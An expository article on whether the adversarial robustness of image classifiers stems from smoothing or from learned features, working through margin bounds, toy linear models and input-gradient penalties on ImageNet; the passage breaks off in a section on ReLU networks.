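# Does adversarial robustness come from smoothing or from different learned features?

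## The two explanations and the terms they use

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Since about 2014, researchers have known that someone who knows a neural network trained for this task can make it predict the wrong class by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Some networks, called robust, resist such changes far better than others, and there are two main explanations for this. The smoothing explanation is that a robust network's scores change less when the pixels change. The features explanation is that a robust network relies on different patterns in the picture.

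### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

Any measurement of robustness must specify what the attacker may do. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the pixels, and the perturbation budget ε caps its size in some norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's standard public leaderboard, counts an attack as successful if it stays within the budget and the correct class no longer has the highest score. Its budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same. For ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255 in l-infinity, so each colour value may change by up to four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. For CIFAR-10, which contains very small pictures in ten classes,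 it is 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers run attacks and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the picture a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's error and brings it back inside the budget if it leaves. AutoAttack, the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, runs four attacks in sequence, one of which needs no gradients. Its bound can still be loose. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, one model has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, and RobustBench ranks it by the lower figure.

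The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the right labels for the attacked pictures. Written out, it is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its label, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the trainer solves the outer one. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum.

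The top ImageNet entry on RobustBench, from *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), classifies 78.62% of unaltered pictures correctly and 59.68% under AutoAttack at 4/255. In the same table, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common older network, gets 76.52% and 0.00%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no model in RobustBench newer than 2024. (Bunzel ranks on AutoAttack alone and puts a different network first, at 62.12%; RobustBench lists that network at 58.92%.) Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher figure, 71.0%, for a model with a billion parameters trained on about a billion images.

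### Margin, Lipschitz constant and input gradient

Write $s_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$, and $d_j(x) = s_y(x) - s_j(x)$ for the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$. The margin $m(x)$ is the smallest of these leads, and it is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. A Lipschitz constant caps how fast a function can change. Let $L$ be a number such that, for every rival $j$ and any two pictures,

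$$|d_j(x') - d_j(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\|.$$

Now let an attacker add δ. The lead over any rival can fall by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so

$$d_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; d_j(x) - L\|\delta\| \;\ge\; m(x) - L\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\| < m(x)/L$. Within that radius, no other class can score higher than the correct one, so the prediction cannot change. With a margin of 3 and a constant of 2, the radius is 1.5. Here $L$ is the constant for the *difference* between two scores. If each score has constant $K$, then $L$ may be as large as $2K$, since one score can fall while the other rises.

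The radius $m(x)/L$ is only a lower bound on robustness. A network can be far more robust than that because a global Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions that contain no photographs. A local constant, which holds within a ball around one picture, gives a tighter radius (up to the edge of the ball) but is hard to compute for a deep network.

Most experiments therefore fall back on the input gradient, the derivative of a score or of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation,

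$$d_j(x+\delta) \approx d_j(x) + \langle \nabla d_j(x),\, \delta\rangle.$$

Under this approximation, the worst l2 perturbation lowers the lead by ε times the l2 norm of the gradient. The worst l-infinity perturbation lowers it by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, because the attacker can change every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. The approximation can fail when the network is nearly flat at the picture itself but steep a short distance away. The small gradient then makes the network look more robust than it is, and it misleads any attack that follows gradients.

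### Why only relative sensitivity counts

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 100 makes the Lipschitz constant $L of each score difference 100 times smaller, along with every gradient of a score. By either measure, the network is now 100 times smoother. But the order of the scores doesn't change, so the network makes the same prediction on every input and has the same adversarial examples. The margin $m(x)$ also shrinks by a factor of 100, so $m(x)/L$ stays the same. Robustness therefore depends on relative sensitivity, which is sensitivity divided by margin.

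The gradient of the loss is even less reliable on this point. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the lead of the correct class, and the norm of its gradient is $\|\nabla d\|/(1+e^{d})$. If the lead and the norm of its gradient are both 1, the loss gradient has norm 0.27. Dividing the scores by 100 reduces it to about 0.005. Multiplying them by 100 reduces it to below $10^{-41}$, because the predicted probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that the loss is almost flat. Both rescalings make the loss less sensitive without changing any decisions. AutoAttack guards against this. As Croce and colleagues describe it, one of its attacks follows a loss built from a ratio of score differences, which rescaling does not change.

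So we can't tell whether a method improved robustness just from knowing that it reduced the gradient norm. We also need to know how the margin changed.

### What counts as a feature

Most papers on the features account use the definition of a feature from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and defines a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature might measure how furry the animal in a picture is, or the strength of a faint texture that no person would notice.

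A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives an attacker who does the worst the budget allows on every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It is good evidence of the class on clean pictures, but under attack it points, on average, to the wrong class. A classifier in this framework takes the sign of a weighted sum of features, and ordinary training does not favor a robust feature over a non-robust one that predicts the label equally well.

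These definitions already contain a condition on sensitivity. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L_f$, an attacker can lower $y f(x)$ by at most $L_f\varepsilon$, so the second expectation is at least $\rho - L_f\varepsilon$. Any feature with $L_f < \rho/\varepsilon$ is therefore robustly useful. This is the margin bound with usefulness in place of the margin, and the unit variance requirement rules out lowering $L_f$ by simply dividing $f$ by 100. "The network uses robust features" and "the network has low relative sensitivity" are thus overlapping descriptions, so showing that one is true does not show that the other is false.

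Under these definitions, a feature can also count as useful and non-robust even though everything predictive in it is robust. This can happen when the feature is the sum of a robust, predictive feature and a strong but meaningless one that an attacker can easily flip. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation for their results.

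### Each explanation at its strongest

The margin bound is a theorem that holds for every classifier, whatever patterns it uses. The converse nearly holds too. If the first-order approximation is good at a picture, a network that keeps its prediction for every perturbation within the budget must have low relative sensitivity there. A defender of smoothing can conclude that features don't matter. Any method that lowers relative sensitivity near the data should raise robust accuracy, even one that uses no adversarial examples, such as the penalty on the norm of the loss gradient in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024).

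This is nearly true by definition. If low relative sensitivity is almost the same thing as robustness, pointing to it explains little. It doesn't explain why ordinary training produces networks that are so steep relative to their margins.

In the features account, Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to "sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". Some patterns that predict the label well are very faint, and a network that bases its decision on a faint pattern has to respond strongly to faint changes. Its high sensitivity comes from the features it uses, so nobody can remove the sensitivity while leaving those features in place. If this account is right, ordinary training should produce a robust network when the training pictures are altered so that only robust features predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues ran that experiment.

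The feature explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained separately. We would expect this if both networks learned the same faint patterns from the data, but steepness alone doesn't explain why two networks would be steep in the same directions. Robust models' lower accuracy on clean images is weaker support. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found the robust models 8.52 percentage points less accurate on average. Giving up useful patterns would lower accuracy, but so would forcing a network to fit the data with a flatter function.

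People often add to the features account the claim that robust networks use the same features as humans. The definitions don't require this. Robust networks may well use different features from standard ones, but those features are not simply the ones humans use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,008 generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched the human choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be one half, because exactly one of the two can agree with a given person on each picture. Seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the pictures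 are a better guide. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments on this topic tend to mix questions that need different evidence. One question is what differs between robust and standard networks. Both explanations can be right about this, so observed differences may not decide between them. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse, low-frequency content. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranked 38 models by how well the strong parts of the input gradient line up with the edges in a picture. This ranking agreed with attack-based rankings on 83.72% of pairs, more than an existing method that estimates the distance to the decision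 boundary from margins and gradients. Much of the agreement disappeared when the gradient's values were shuffled to new positions without changing them, so the gradient's pattern carries information about robustness that its size does not. A pure smoothing account has difficulty explaining this result, but the models differ in many ways at once, and a correlation across them cannot show what made any one of them robust.

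Which intervention is *enough* to produce robustness is a separate question. Several may be, so the success of a gradient penalty does not imply that changing the training data would fail, or vice versa.

It can also be unclear which property follows from the other, smoothness or a change in features. If a gradient penalty makes a network robust, the network may have kept its features and become less sensitive to them. Or the penalty may have penalized the use of faint patterns so heavily that the network dropped them, and this change in features made it robust. Robust accuracy would be the same in both cases.

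To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change one factor and measure both the other factor and robustness. The experimenter can lower relative sensitivity, through a penalty or the architecture, and check whether the network's features change. If robustness rises and the features don't change, smoothing was enough. The experimenter can also change which features predict the label, train with no pressure towards smoothness, and check whether relative sensitivity falls. If it does, low sensitivity is a consequence of the features, at least in that setting.

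Features are hard to measure in a large network because nobody has a list of them. Researchers often judge them from input gradients. If the gradient resembles the object, they infer that the network uses features of the object. But the norm of the same gradient is also the usual measure of sensitivity, so an experiment that uses one gradient for both does not measure them independently. In the most informative tests, researchers identify the features separately, either by controlling what the training data contain or by using models small enough that the features are known in advance.

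## A linear classifier worked through with numbers

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a classification problem small enough to solve by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, which play the part of pixels:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)\ \text{independently.}$$

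We call $x_1$ the strong feature and the others the weak features. This example uses $p = 0.95$ and $d = 400$ weak features with $\eta = 0.1$. The attacker may change each feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (an l-infinity bound).

### Two classifiers with the same gradient norm

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 400 has mean $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that predicts this sign is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

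Now the attacker moves every weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong label. The average shifts from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. The same attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which does not change its sign, so a classifier that uses $x_1$ is still 95% accurate.

Averaging reduces noise because independent errors mostly cancel, but the attacker's changes add up because they all push the score in the same direction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this is true of linear models in general, so with enough inputs, many tiny changes produce a large change in the score. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

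The gradient norm doesn't reflect this difference. The averaging classifier has 400 weights of 1/400 and the other has a single weight of 1, so both gradients have an l1 norm of 1. But a typical correct prediction has a margin of 0.1 for the average and 1 for the strong feature, so the budget of 0.2 is larger than the first margin and smaller than the second.

To compare the two as features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, we have to scale both to unit variance. The weak average has variance $0.1^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0125$, so we divide it by 0.112, which raises its gradient norm to about 8.9. The strong feature already has variance 1. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for what an attack does to the usefulness of any linear feature $a^\top x$ with mean zero:

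$$\text{usefulness under attack} = \text{usefulness} - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\text{standard deviation of } a^\top x}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the l1 norm for an l-infinity attacker. The full expression equals $0.89 - 0.2 \times 8.9 \approx -0.89$ for the weak average and $0.90 - 0.2 = 0.70$ for the strong feature.

| | Average of weak features | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|
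| Clean accuracy | 97.7% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy | 2.3% | 95% |
| Gradient norm (l1) | 1 | 1 |
| Typical margin | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient norm at unit variance | 8.9 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Usefulness under attack | −0.89 | 0.70 |

These results depend on the norm. For an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.2, the l2 norm of the gradient is 0.05 for the average and 1 for the strong feature. The attack then lowers the average by only 0.01, and the averaging classifier still gets 96.4% accuracy, more than the strong feature gets. The weak average is therefore a robust feature against this attacker, though not against the previous one.

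### The exact penalty

Take any linear score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, with margin $y\,s(x)$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the first-order estimate of the worst l-infinity attack is exact here: the margin falls by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the loss $g$ decreases as the margin grows, the worst case is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\big(y\,s(x+\delta)\big) \;=\; g\big(y\,s(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

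Adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with ε times the gradient norm subtracted from every margin. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for logistic regression. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) covers other norms by replacing the l1 norm with the dual norm. It describes adversarial training as "an implicit smoothing", since it fits one label to the whole neighbourhood of each input.

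The penalty sits inside the loss function, whereas ordinary weight decay adds a multiple of the weight norm to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty can therefore fade once the margins are large, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. In their experiments with small networks on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but l1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%.

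Shrinking all the weights reduces the penalty, but it also shrinks the margin. We should therefore fix the average margin, say at 1, and ask which weights make the penalty smallest. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9 to the average margin, and a unit on a weak feature adds 0.1. Reaching 1 takes a total weight of 1.11 with only the strong feature and 10 with only weak features. Any mixture falls in between, so using the strong feature alone gives the smallest gradient norm. Under attack, the average margin is 0.78 with the strong feature alone and −1 with only weak features.

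In this model, smoothing and feature selection are the same operation. We smoothed by looking for the flattest classifier with a given margin, and the classifier we found ignores 400 of the 401 features.

The calculation uses average margins, and a real loss also depends on the noise. Tsipras and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a linear support vector machine, whose loss is $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin})$. Under attack, a weak feature with a positive weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i(\eta-\varepsilon)$ on average, which is negative, plus some noise. The loss is convex, so removing both cannot raise it on average. Adversarial training therefore gives every weak feature a weight of zero, and the classifier has accuracy $p$ both on clean inputs and under any budget below 1. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. (The theorem assumes $\eta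 \ge 4/\sqrt d$, which for η = 0.1 means at least 1,600 weak features.)

Tsipras and colleagues found something similar on real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, treating each pixel as a feature. The identity suggests that a pixel helps under attack only if its correlation with the label, $|\mathbb E[y x_i]|$, is at least ε. The ordinary classifier put weight even on very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one put none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one, so removing the weak features was enough in this case.

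### When the penalty fails to select

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, studied linear classifiers on data made of blocks of features, each with its own variance, vulnerability to attack and importance for the label. With only one block and plenty of data, adversarial training makes almost no difference to clean or robust error. This is what we should expect if the benefit comes from selecting among features, because when all features are alike, a uniform penalty can only shrink the weights together.

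When the two blocks differed in robustness, protecting the non-robust block more strongly during training raised clean error and reduced the number of correct predictions that an attacker could flip. Tanner and colleagues also found that a classifier can resist attacks without losing accuracy when they are in directions that carry no information about the label, and that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from directions that do carry such information.

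Selection can also fail because of the training procedure. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues extended the zero-weight result beyond normal distributions, but only for training that minimises the exact worst-case loss. They also studied training that alternates between computing the attack on the current weights and refitting the weights completely to the attacked data. In the worked example, an attack on positive weights moves the weak features' means from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, so refitting makes the weights negative. The next attack moves the means from $0.1y$ to $0.3y$, and refitting makes the weights positive again. In their experiment on synthetic data, a classifier trained by alternation kept using the weak features and had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Practical adversarial training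 takes small steps instead of refitting completely each time, so this result shows how the procedure can fail more than it predicts how large networks will behave.

### The trade-off theorem

The most accurate classifier for the worked example uses all the features. Its score is about $2.94\,x_1 + 0.2\sum_{i\ge2} x_i$, and it gets 99.2% on clean inputs and 7.5% under attack. Could a cleverer classifier, perhaps a deep network, do well on both? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. If $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

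$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature attains.

The proof needs only one attack. The attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label and leaves the strong feature alone, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature then looks just like a clean input with label −1 and an incorrect strong feature, so any answer the classifier gives is right for one and wrong for the other. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as incorrect ones, so for each percentage point of accuracy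 the classifier loses on these clean inputs, it gains 19 points under attack. On attacked inputs with an incorrect strong feature, it gains only 1/19 of a point for each point lost. A classifier with error δ on clean inputs therefore has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack.

This argument assumes neither linearity nor smoothness, so it applies to all classifiers, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result about linear ones. For this data, no amount of smoothing can make a classifier robust if it relies on the weak features, because under attack those features are real evidence for the wrong class.

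How far this example applies to photographs depends on whether an attacker can do the same to them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that pictures from different classes lie well apart in real image datasets. They proved that a locally Lipschitz function can then be both accurate and robust, and attributed the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that don't make networks smooth enough near the data or don't generalise well enough. Tsipras and colleagues had acknowledged that their own data allows no classifier that is both robust and very accurate. They added that even where one exists, ordinary training may settle on brittle features, and Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional example in which this happens. Yang and colleagues' result is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off on real images, but not against the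 claim that standard networks rely on non-robust features.

### Robust training of a Gaussian model

In the Tsipras model, the classifier either keeps or drops a feature. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model with a more gradual outcome. Inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma_*$. The learner estimates the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood and predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It therefore gives a direction a large weight if the difference between the classes along it is large relative to the noise, even when both are tiny.

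In the robust version, an attacker with an l2 budget moves each input so as to make it as improbable as possible under the learned distribution of its class. Ilyas and colleagues proved that for small budgets the learner still finds the true mean, but that its covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma_* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where λ falls as the budget grows. With no attacker, λ is infinite and $\Sigma_r = \Sigma_*$. As the budget grows, the formula blends in more of the identity matrix $I$, as if every direction were noisier than it is. (The proof relaxes the problem slightly: the attacker has to respect the budget on average, not on every input.)

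In a two-dimensional example, let the mean be $(1,\,0.2)$ and the variances 1 and 0.01. Ordinary training gives weights $(1,\,20)$, so the classifier relies mostly on the second direction, which has a small mean but little noise. Robust training with λ = 10, which corresponds to an l2 budget of about 0.285, gives learned variances of 1.19 and 0.137 and weights $(0.84,\,1.46)$, so the classifier still uses the second direction, but far less. Clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 90.8%. Under an attack with the same budget, the ordinary classifier's accuracy is 38% and the robust one's is 78%.

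The average margin divided by the gradient's l2 norm rises from 0.25 to 0.67, so relative sensitivity has fallen, because the weights moved between directions. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the class means also shrinks, from 76° to 49°. Ilyas and colleagues proved a worst-case version of this and offered it as an explanation for why the gradients of robust networks look more like objects. In this example, the same reweighting lowers sensitivity and makes the gradient resemble the difference between the classes.

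### From linear classifiers to networks

The last layer of a typical network is linear, so a score has the form $s(x) = \sum_k a_k f_k(x)$ plus a constant, where the $f_k$ are the features that the earlier layers compute. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla s(x) = \sum_k a_k\,\nabla f_k(x).$$

A network's gradient is thus the weighted sum of its features' gradients. A network that puts a lot of weight on features that are steep relative to their usefulness will usually be steep relative to its margin.

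Suppose the classifier mixes the two unit-variance features, with a share $t$ of the weight on the weak average and $1-t$ on the strong feature. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the average clean margin barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.89, but the l1 norm of the gradient rises from 1 to 8.9. Once $t$ exceeds 0.44, the average margin under attack is negative. All the variation in sensitivity comes from how the classifier weights the two features. This is the simplest argument that low sensitivity is a consequence of the features. The argument isn't conclusive for networks, because the gradients of two steep features can point in opposite directions and cancel.

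The equation doesn't establish which side causes the other to change. A training method that penalises the gradient norm can lower it only by changing the right-hand side. It can shrink all the $a_k$ by the same factor, but this only rescales the output and doesn't improve robustness. It can move weight from steep features to flatter ones, as the l1 penalty does above. Or it can change the features themselves, so that each $f_k$ responds less to small changes near the data while remaining just as useful.

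### What linear models cannot show

Linear models have no room for reshaping. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a linear model can't be constant near each training point and still give different outputs to different points, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. Suppose we replace the strong feature by

$$h(x_1) = \max\big(-1,\ \min(1,\ x_1/0.8)\big).$$

On clean data, $h$ equals $x_1$. But $h$ is flat beyond ±0.8, so its gradient is zero at every clean input and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can't change it. Its usefulness under attack rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Between −0.8 and 0.8 its slope is 1.25, so its global Lipschitz constant is higher than before. Robust accuracy stays at 95%, but the classifier now has a larger margin under attack.

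Under the formal definition, $h$ is a different feature from $x_1$ because it is a different function, but in the everyday sense the classifier uses the same evidence as before and is less sensitive to it. In cases like this, which require curvature, smoothing could work without changing which evidence the network uses.

Curvature also matters for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Morris and colleagues discuss Nakkiran's proposal that robust training reduces accuracy when the available classifiers are too simple. They studied classifiers of arbitrary shape and proved that, under conditions on the data, adversarial training learns a boundary within a constant times ε of the most accurate boundary if that boundary is smooth, and within a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. This limits how far the boundary moves, but not necessarily how much accuracy is lost. In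 the worked example, a typical input lies only about 0.13 from the most accurate classifier's boundary, so moving that boundary by 0.2 could change most of the predictions.

The models above also leave out feature learning. Their features come with the data, and training only sets the weight on each one. A deep network learns its features from the pixels, so a penalty on its gradient may also change which patterns the $f_k$ detect.

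## Penalising the input gradient on ImageNet

The strongest evidence for the smoothing explanation comes from networks trained only on clean images, with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. On ImageNet, their robust accuracy comes within five percentage points of that of adversarially trained networks. The penalty does not refer to any particular pattern in the image.

### From the adversarial loss to a penalty

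Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst perturbation in the budget. Over a small enough distance the loss is nearly linear, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\langle\nabla\ell(x),\delta\rangle\;=\;\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*.$$

As before, $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm (l1 for an l-infinity attacker). Changing every pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient attains this maximum, and this step is itself an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Minimising the right-hand side requires only the gradient at the clean picture, so no attack is needed.

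For a linear classifier, the corresponding identity was exact and the penalty was inside the loss. Here the penalty is outside the loss, so it can understate how much a perturbation raises the loss when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by 4, and the worst perturbation lowers the lead by 6. The prediction flips, and the loss rises from 0.02 to 2.13. But the penalty is only $6/(1+e^4) \approx 0.11$, because the loss is almost flat where the lead is large. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, give the penalty for many classes as $\varepsilon\|\nabla p\|_*/p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. A network can therefore shrink the penalty on the pictures it gets right by scaling up its scores, without becoming harder to fool.

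### Why researchers expected little from it

Drucker and LeCun introduced this kind of training in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using small networks that classified digits and letters. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks well, but seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on themselves. Ross and Doshi-Velez also noticed that the penalised networks' gradients were easier to interpret, and that the images that fooled these networks often looked like the wrong class to people too.

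The same experiments exposed a problem with another defence, defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. On two of the three datasets, the distilled networks' loss gradients had vanished, so FGSM left the pictures unchanged and the resulting examples fooled no network. But perturbations made on other networks easily fooled the distilled ones. Researchers call this gradient masking, and after several such cases they became suspicious of any defence that worked by making gradients small.

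Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what else a small gradient needs in order to guarantee robustness. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which the margin can fall below its linear prediction under a perturbation of size ε or less. The prediction cannot change within the budget if

$$\frac{m(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_*}\;\ge\;\varepsilon.$$

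This is the earlier condition on relative sensitivity with a correction for curvature. Ordinary training increases the margin and the penalty reduces the gradient, but the exact penalty does not limit ω. Finlay and Oberman estimated the gradient norm from the change in the loss over a short step, which also penalises some of the curvature.

On CIFAR-10, their best penalised network had 41% robust accuracy at 8/255 in l-infinity, against 54% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was higher (91% against 84%). The results were much weaker on ImageNet, where they used only an l2 penalty. At 8/255, the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 96% of the attacked pictures. They noted that the penalty had not previously been competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

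### The result on ImageNet

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba applied the penalty to Swin-B, a mid-sized transformer for images. They started from an ordinarily trained network and trained it for another 100 epochs (passes through the data) on

$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1,$$

with $\varepsilon = 4/255$. The constant σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. Relative to the loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order approximation would give it. The comparison network started from the same ordinarily trained weights and went through adversarial training with three-step PGD at 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent, under AutoAttack wherever there is a budget.

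| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalised network reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. A heavier penalty raised its robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered its clean accuracy to about 76%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network had 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was eight points higher with the penalty.

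Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for these numbers. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack to guard against it, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made several further checks on the Swin network. Doubling the iterations of the gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by 0.02%. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while perturbations made on the penalised network itself left it with 54%. If the penalised network's own gradients had been useless to an attacker, we would expect the reverse, as with the distilled networks. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

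The network could also have lowered the penalty by becoming overconfident, as an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same paper seems to have done on a few pictures. Ten-step PGD failed to fool the ResNet-50 on 0.25% of pictures, where the l1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack brought its accuracy to zero, so PGD probably failed on those pictures because the loss was so flat that there was almost no gradient to follow. If the penalised Swin had relied on overconfidence, an attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores should have broken it. Adding such an attack, along with one that aims directly at the decision boundary, raised the success rate by only 0.08%. The training recipe also softens the labels and blends pictures together, which discourages extreme confidence.

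So the penalty lowered relative sensitivity, but it is harder to say by how much, because the paper gives norms for the gradient of the loss, not of the margin. No independent replication on ImageNet seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### Why the penalty fails with ReLU

Most older image networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. Newer ones, including Swin, use smooth functions such as GeLU and SiLU, which have a similar shape without the sharp corner at zero. To test whether this difference explains the earlier failures, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues swapped the activation function in one pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned it briefly to recover its accuracy, and then trained it for 50 epochs with each method.

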